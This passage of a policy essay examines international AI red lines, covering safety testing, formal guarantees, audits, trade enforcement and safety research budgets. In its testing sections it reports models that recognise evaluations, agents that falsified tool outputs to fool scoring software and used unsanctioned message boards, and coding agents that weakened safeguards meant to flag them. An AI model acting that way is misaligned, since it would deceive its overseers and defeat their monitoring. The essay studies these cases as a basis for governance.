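For weapons, the ideal test is a controlled trial. One group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, another uses only the internet and textbooks, and the testers compare the results. The results depend heavily on who takes part, because a model may help a novice a lot and an expert hardly at all, or save an expert months on a step where a novice would fail even with its help. No trial can ethically include the last stages of building a weapon, so testers have to extrapolate from safe parts of the process.

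Developers have had trouble getting a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it released ChatGPT agent that July, saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

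Under the Beijing burden of proof, a model on its own fails if the company cannot rule out that it crosses a red line. The companies argue that the red line should apply to the whole product, including the filters that block dangerous requests. That is reasonable as long as the filters work and the weights stay private. According to Tsinghua University, the London declaration treats events in cybersecurity as a warning about biological risks, so its signatories evidently do not assume that the uncertainty will turn out to be harmless.

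### Why clean tests prove so little

Suppose a developer runs a model *n* times and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, a model could still fail one time in a hundred. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean runs, and a service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce a thousand failures daily. GPT-5 had no successes in 47 replication runs, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, and that limit applies only to the instructions and software that Air and colleagues used. Fudan's experience suggests that better software can change the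 result.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model might recognise 99 percent of tests and behave perfectly in those, but fail one time in ten whenever it thinks the situation is real. It would then fail 0.1 percent of tests, which gives it a 74 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The developer would report a failure rate of at most 1 percent for a model that fails in 10 percent of real uses.

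According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Bengio, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more doubtful in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They graded 19 studies and found the evidence for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", partly because models may be repeating memorised facts. But they covered only models available up to mid-2025. They also rated replication "speculative" based on two conflicting studies, and the 2026 results have since superseded that rating.

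Uuk and colleagues rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", and it had the broadest evidence of the eight properties they examined. None of the studies showed convincingly that its findings carry over to real use. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to show this for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous.

The Hugging Face transcripts contain attempts at deception, mostly aimed at the scoring software. According to Greenblatt, more than 7 percent of the transcripts included tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the ones the investigators saw were crude trials and easy to spot. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, which falls short of "consistently" misleading designers or regulators. But a system that consistently misled them would leave few failed attempts to find.

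### Guarantees and proofs

More testing cannot fully solve these problems, which is presumably why the Beijing signatories also mentioned quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. A quantitative guarantee has to hold in actual use. The developer therefore needs either a justified account of how use differs from testing or a safeguard whose reliability testers can measure separately from the model.

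Two months after the Beijing meeting, Bengio and Russell joined David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others in publishing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes how such guarantees might work. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system's actions satisfy the specification within the model. The verifier could produce a proof or, failing that, a bound on the probability of harm.

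Critics focus on the model of the world that a safety proof relies on. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe people, cells or societies accurately enough to prove what will happen to them. AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so proving things takes much less work, but writing a correct specification of "does not help to design a weapon" is still about as hard as it was.

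The objection is weaker for software. Engineers can specify precisely which files a program may read and which machines it may contact, and prove that a small, carefully written control program enforces those limits. Such a proof would help against replication and some cyberattacks, but it would not show whether the model would try to escape or could persuade a person to let it out.

### Early warnings and outside evaluators

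At its Venice meeting in September 2024, IDAIS proposed a procedure for applying the Beijing burden of proof. States would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

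The replication results show that early warning depends heavily on where the threshold is set. If Anthropic had run the 2026 test on each new model with a warning threshold of 10 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 would have triggered it in November 2025, three months before Opus 4.6 reached 81 percent. A threshold of 20 percent would have given no warning before Opus 4.6, because the score jumped from 16 percent to 81 percent. When progress is this fast, a warning threshold has to be so low that it seems overly cautious when it is set.

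A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence. A developer might argue that its model cannot break into defended systems, that separate controls would stop it if it could, and that monitors would notice an attempt. Reviewers can then challenge each claim. The Venice signatories wanted "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community", which is a high bar because tests that find no problem prove little. They also wanted monitoring after release, with automatic shutdown if someone runs a model outside the conditions its safety case assumes.

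Automation makes the volume of testing manageable. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped the evaluators conclude that sandbagging was unlikely, and that it caught many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether anything in the model's development could make the results misleading. Automated review depends on the model's reasoning being readable and honest, and on the monitors staying on. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

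Outside evaluators can check more than test scores when they work inside an AI company. For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to staff and received about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the raw reasoning. They took no payment. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow scope, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended. Nearly all the data came from a single week, although Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. California's lawsuit suggests that a voluntary inquiry can miss a lot. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents of lost control, then acknowledged more than 80 to state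 investigators. OpenAI replied that it has been transparent and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. The Venice statement goes further by calling on states to mandate audits by third parties with access to whatever staff, systems and records they need to verify a developer's claims. An auditor with that right of access could have asked about the other incidents without first negotiating permission.

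## Can countries enforce the red lines and share safety research?

An auditor has a legal right to inspect an AI company only if a government grants it. To give governments a reason to pass laws granting this right, the Beijing signatories proposed that a country lose access to global markets if an international audit found that its rules fell short of the global standard.

Robert Trager, one of the signatories, had helped design a fuller version the year before. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and normally leave national regulators to supervise companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them, whereas the Beijing clause mentions only regulations. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI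 from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

Each country would still be tempted to let others do the punishing. A government that bans a popular foreign product annoys its own consumers, while other countries gain the extra safety without having to do the same. Trager and colleagues' strongest version makes the import ban a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own certificate. Enforcement then happens by default, unless governments organise to stop it. They acknowledge that the agreement could unravel if a few big markets left.

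### Lessons from aviation and finance

The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards and audits how well countries oversee their airlines. ICAO leaves punishment to governments. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

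The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. It examines both whether a country has the right laws and whether its system works in practice, and it puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list. According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This suggests that outside reviews can get governments to change their rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules reduce money laundering, which is very hard to measure. Similarly, a country could have excellent AI laws and still have dangerous AI.

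*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places such reviews between self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, and inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The reviews are probably about as intrusive as most governments would accept.

But AI is harder than a plane to stop at a border. A foreign airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, while an AI model can serve customers over the internet or arrive as a free download. Aviation regulators also have detailed standards for aircraft safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, to continue their work on AI, but nobody has yet agreed on numerical thresholds for the red lines.

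### Auditing the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, would be the hardest countries to audit. Trager and colleagues would keep international inspectors out of the leading companies in both countries, because inspectors could leak what they learned about how the best models work. American officials would supervise American companies and Chinese officials Chinese ones, so the international auditor would depend heavily on the information those officials chose to provide. Trager and colleagues also suggest giving the most advanced AI countries a greater say in running the organisation, as the IAEA does by reserving board seats for leaders in nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them influence over their own audits.

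An audit of public documents would avoid the problem of access, but it would reveal little about enforcement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, checks whether a country's compliance or market-access arrangements cover AI services from abroad. Its evidence on this comes from public searches, which can show that a rule exists but rarely that officials apply it.

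Exclusion would also hurt these two countries least. A company that earns 90 percent of its revenue at home would lose only a tenth of its sales if it were shut out of every foreign market. A company in a small country that earns 10 percent at home would lose nine tenths. A ban on American AI would also cut the banning countries off from most of the best models. So the penalty is strongest against countries that are unlikely to build the most dangerous systems.

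Refusing to sell chips to a country puts more pressure on it than refusing to buy its software. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China to protect its lead in AI, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Trager and colleagues expect that a country would need a certificate to buy chips, but that having one wouldn't guarantee it could buy them. China would have little reason to change its laws to get a certificate if it still couldn't buy the chips.

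Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. Trager and colleagues think a restriction based on an international standard would probably comply, as long as it reduced the danger and no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. Governments would also have to apply the restriction to their allies.

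A trade penalty could in principle work even against models that a company develops but never sells, because the audit assesses a country's laws, and a country would fail if its laws didn't cover internal models. The regulator would need to find those models first. Trager and colleagues would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and require their operators to report customers who train frontier models. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre, since it would then be reporting on itself.

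Their plan excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, on the grounds that arms control would take much longer to negotiate. The Beijing red lines, however, apply to every AI system. If the market-access rule also covered only civilian AI, a government could keep its certificate while its own laboratories built systems that it forbids its companies to build.

### How the plan changed after Beijing

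In Venice in September 2024, IDAIS proposed an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. It would first ensure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). Penalties such as loss of market access would come later. This order makes more sense than the Beijing roadmap's, since countries are unlikely to accept a penalty before they have seen how the audit works.

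The Venice signatories also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims. For example, a government might have to prove that it had declared all its large training runs without revealing how its models work. The methods could include independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Global funds, financed by many governments and philanthropists, would pay for the research so that no single country controlled it.

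The Beijing list of red lines mixed what an AI system can do with what it tends to do. In Shanghai in July 2025, IDAIS signatories called for red lines that countries could verify, and wanted each one to account for both.

The London meeting of April 2026 was about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their statement, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the signatories predict that groups with very few resources will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability above which a model would be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they asked countries to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which works even if a dangerous model has already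 spread.

Under the London text, leading countries would build their own capacity to test models, and the United States and China would have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The text includes no international audit of national rules and no market penalty. This plan is more modest but may stand a better chance, because both governments have reason to fear terrorists using AI and neither has to let the other judge its laws.

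### What governments have agreed

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. They will almost certainly miss that date. On 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at the end of a summit in Barbados, whose official call to action concentrated on investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, so his successor will have to meet his one-year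 deadline.

Many governments want binding rules. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Earlier that month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

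US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). As long as that is American policy, an international audit with market penalties would have to begin without the country whose companies make most of the leading models.

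Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. The two governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and at a summit in Washington days after his UN speech they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but set no limits on what either side may build. The channel could still be valuable in an emergency, when one government might otherwise mistake an AI system's attack for a deliberate one by the other.

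The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has even less power to enforce anything. The General Assembly created it in 2025 to document what scientists agree and disagree on. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) calls this a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". The panel could supply evidence for a global standard but not impose one. China has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which MLex describes as the first intergovernmental AI body. It is open to all countries and aims to narrow the global AI divide, which fits the Beijing roadmap's demand for shared benefits better than its demand for enforcement.

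Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. A few of these signatories matter more to enforcement because they build frontier models. But the call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

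### Export controls as non-proliferation

The roadmap calls for governments to keep the most dangerous technologies from spreading, and some are acting on this alone. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt.

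China's commerce ministry said one aim of the draft controls was to prevent misuse. But the draft would still let a criminal abroad use a model, which is all that misuse requires. The controls would do more to keep Chinese know-how from foreign competitors. By contrast, the American order against Anthropic's models in June took them offline.

National controls of this kind can slow the spread of a technology without a treaty. They also tempt governments to label any technology that gives them a commercial lead as dangerous. The Beijing signatories wanted multilateral institutions to manage the restrictions and the sharing of benefits, which would make that abuse harder.

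### Which research can rivals share?

Scientists can cooperate without waiting for a treaty, but joint safety research carries risks. Bucknall and colleagues identify four: the research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden weakness. They then examine four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Easier to share | Riskier to share |
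|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a training run used | Details of chips and data-centre security |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks; a common definition of an AI incident | Detailed national security practices |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests | Computing clusters, which could also train dangerous models |
| Evaluation | Tests for bias or false content | Tests for hacking or weapons; methods for getting the best performance from a model |

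They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. The authors include Bengio, Trager and staff of the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS, so they are hardly neutral about such cooperation, but they are frank about its dangers. Their findings pose a problem for the roadmap, because the red lines need tests for hacking and weapons, which are among the riskiest to share.

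The best way round this is to share methods for checking a result without sharing everything behind it. The Open Skies Treaty took a similar approach to military surveillance. Countries let each other's planes fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance what the other side could see. An AI equivalent might confirm that a developer ran an agreed test and report the score, while keeping the model and the questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, to stop either side from building in a back door.

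Rivals have also shared safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Countries would find it much harder to share an AI safety method that also makes models more useful.

### The networks that exist

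The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, is the closest thing to the roadmap's "global technical network." Its first joint test used two members' software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. When the network first met, in November 2024, its members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. The network therefore makes tests more consistent among friendly countries but does little to build trust between rivals.

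Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. This coalition of existing universities and research institutes gives foreign scientists a partner to talk to, but it is not a single agency with the power to test Chinese companies' models.

Singapore has done more to bring the two sides together. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from China and the West, who produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the list to reflect the spread of more capable AI agents and growing misuse. A shared list can reduce duplicated work, but each country still has to fund its own share.

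Academic exchange is further along than official cooperation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. The visiting programmes that the roadmap asks for would extend these links but also meet suspicion, partly because of the history of Microsoft's research lab in China. The lab opened in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee, one of the executives at the 2024 Beijing meeting. It made major advances in AI but also trained people who went on to build China's AI industry.

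### A third of the budget

The demand that developers and governments spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety came from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023), which appeared shortly before the Oxford statement. The paper called for spending on safety and ethical use to be comparable to spending on capabilities. It did not calculate that a third was needed, so the figure is best read as a judgment about priorities.

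A third is a large share of a research budget. To reach it without cutting other research, a company would have to spend 50 cents on safety for every dollar it spends on that other research. Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement, reported in its Hong Kong listing prospectus about 1.6 billion yuan of research and development costs for the first half of 2025. A third of that would be roughly 530 million yuan, or about $75 million.

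Because the roadmap doesn't define safety spending, a company could also report very different shares of its research budget as safety work. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it can improve both safety and performance. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its research budget on studying dangerous behaviour and 30 percent on this kind of training. It could report a safety share of either 5 or 35 percent, and the higher figure would meet the demand without any new research. A stricter definition would count only work that the company would not do for commercial reasons, but outsiders would struggle to judge its motives.

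No reliable public figure exists for the share that leading developers spend on safety. In the best-known pledge, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team ten months later. Government spending is just as hard to compare. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million, but the share can't be calculated without a total for British public spending on AI research.

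The Venice signatories asked for global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending, while the London signatories asked only for sustained investment. Dropping the fraction made the request easier to accept but impossible to check. Publicly traded companies already report their research costs, so governments could require them to report how much of that goes to safety, using a common definition and listing commercially useful work separately.
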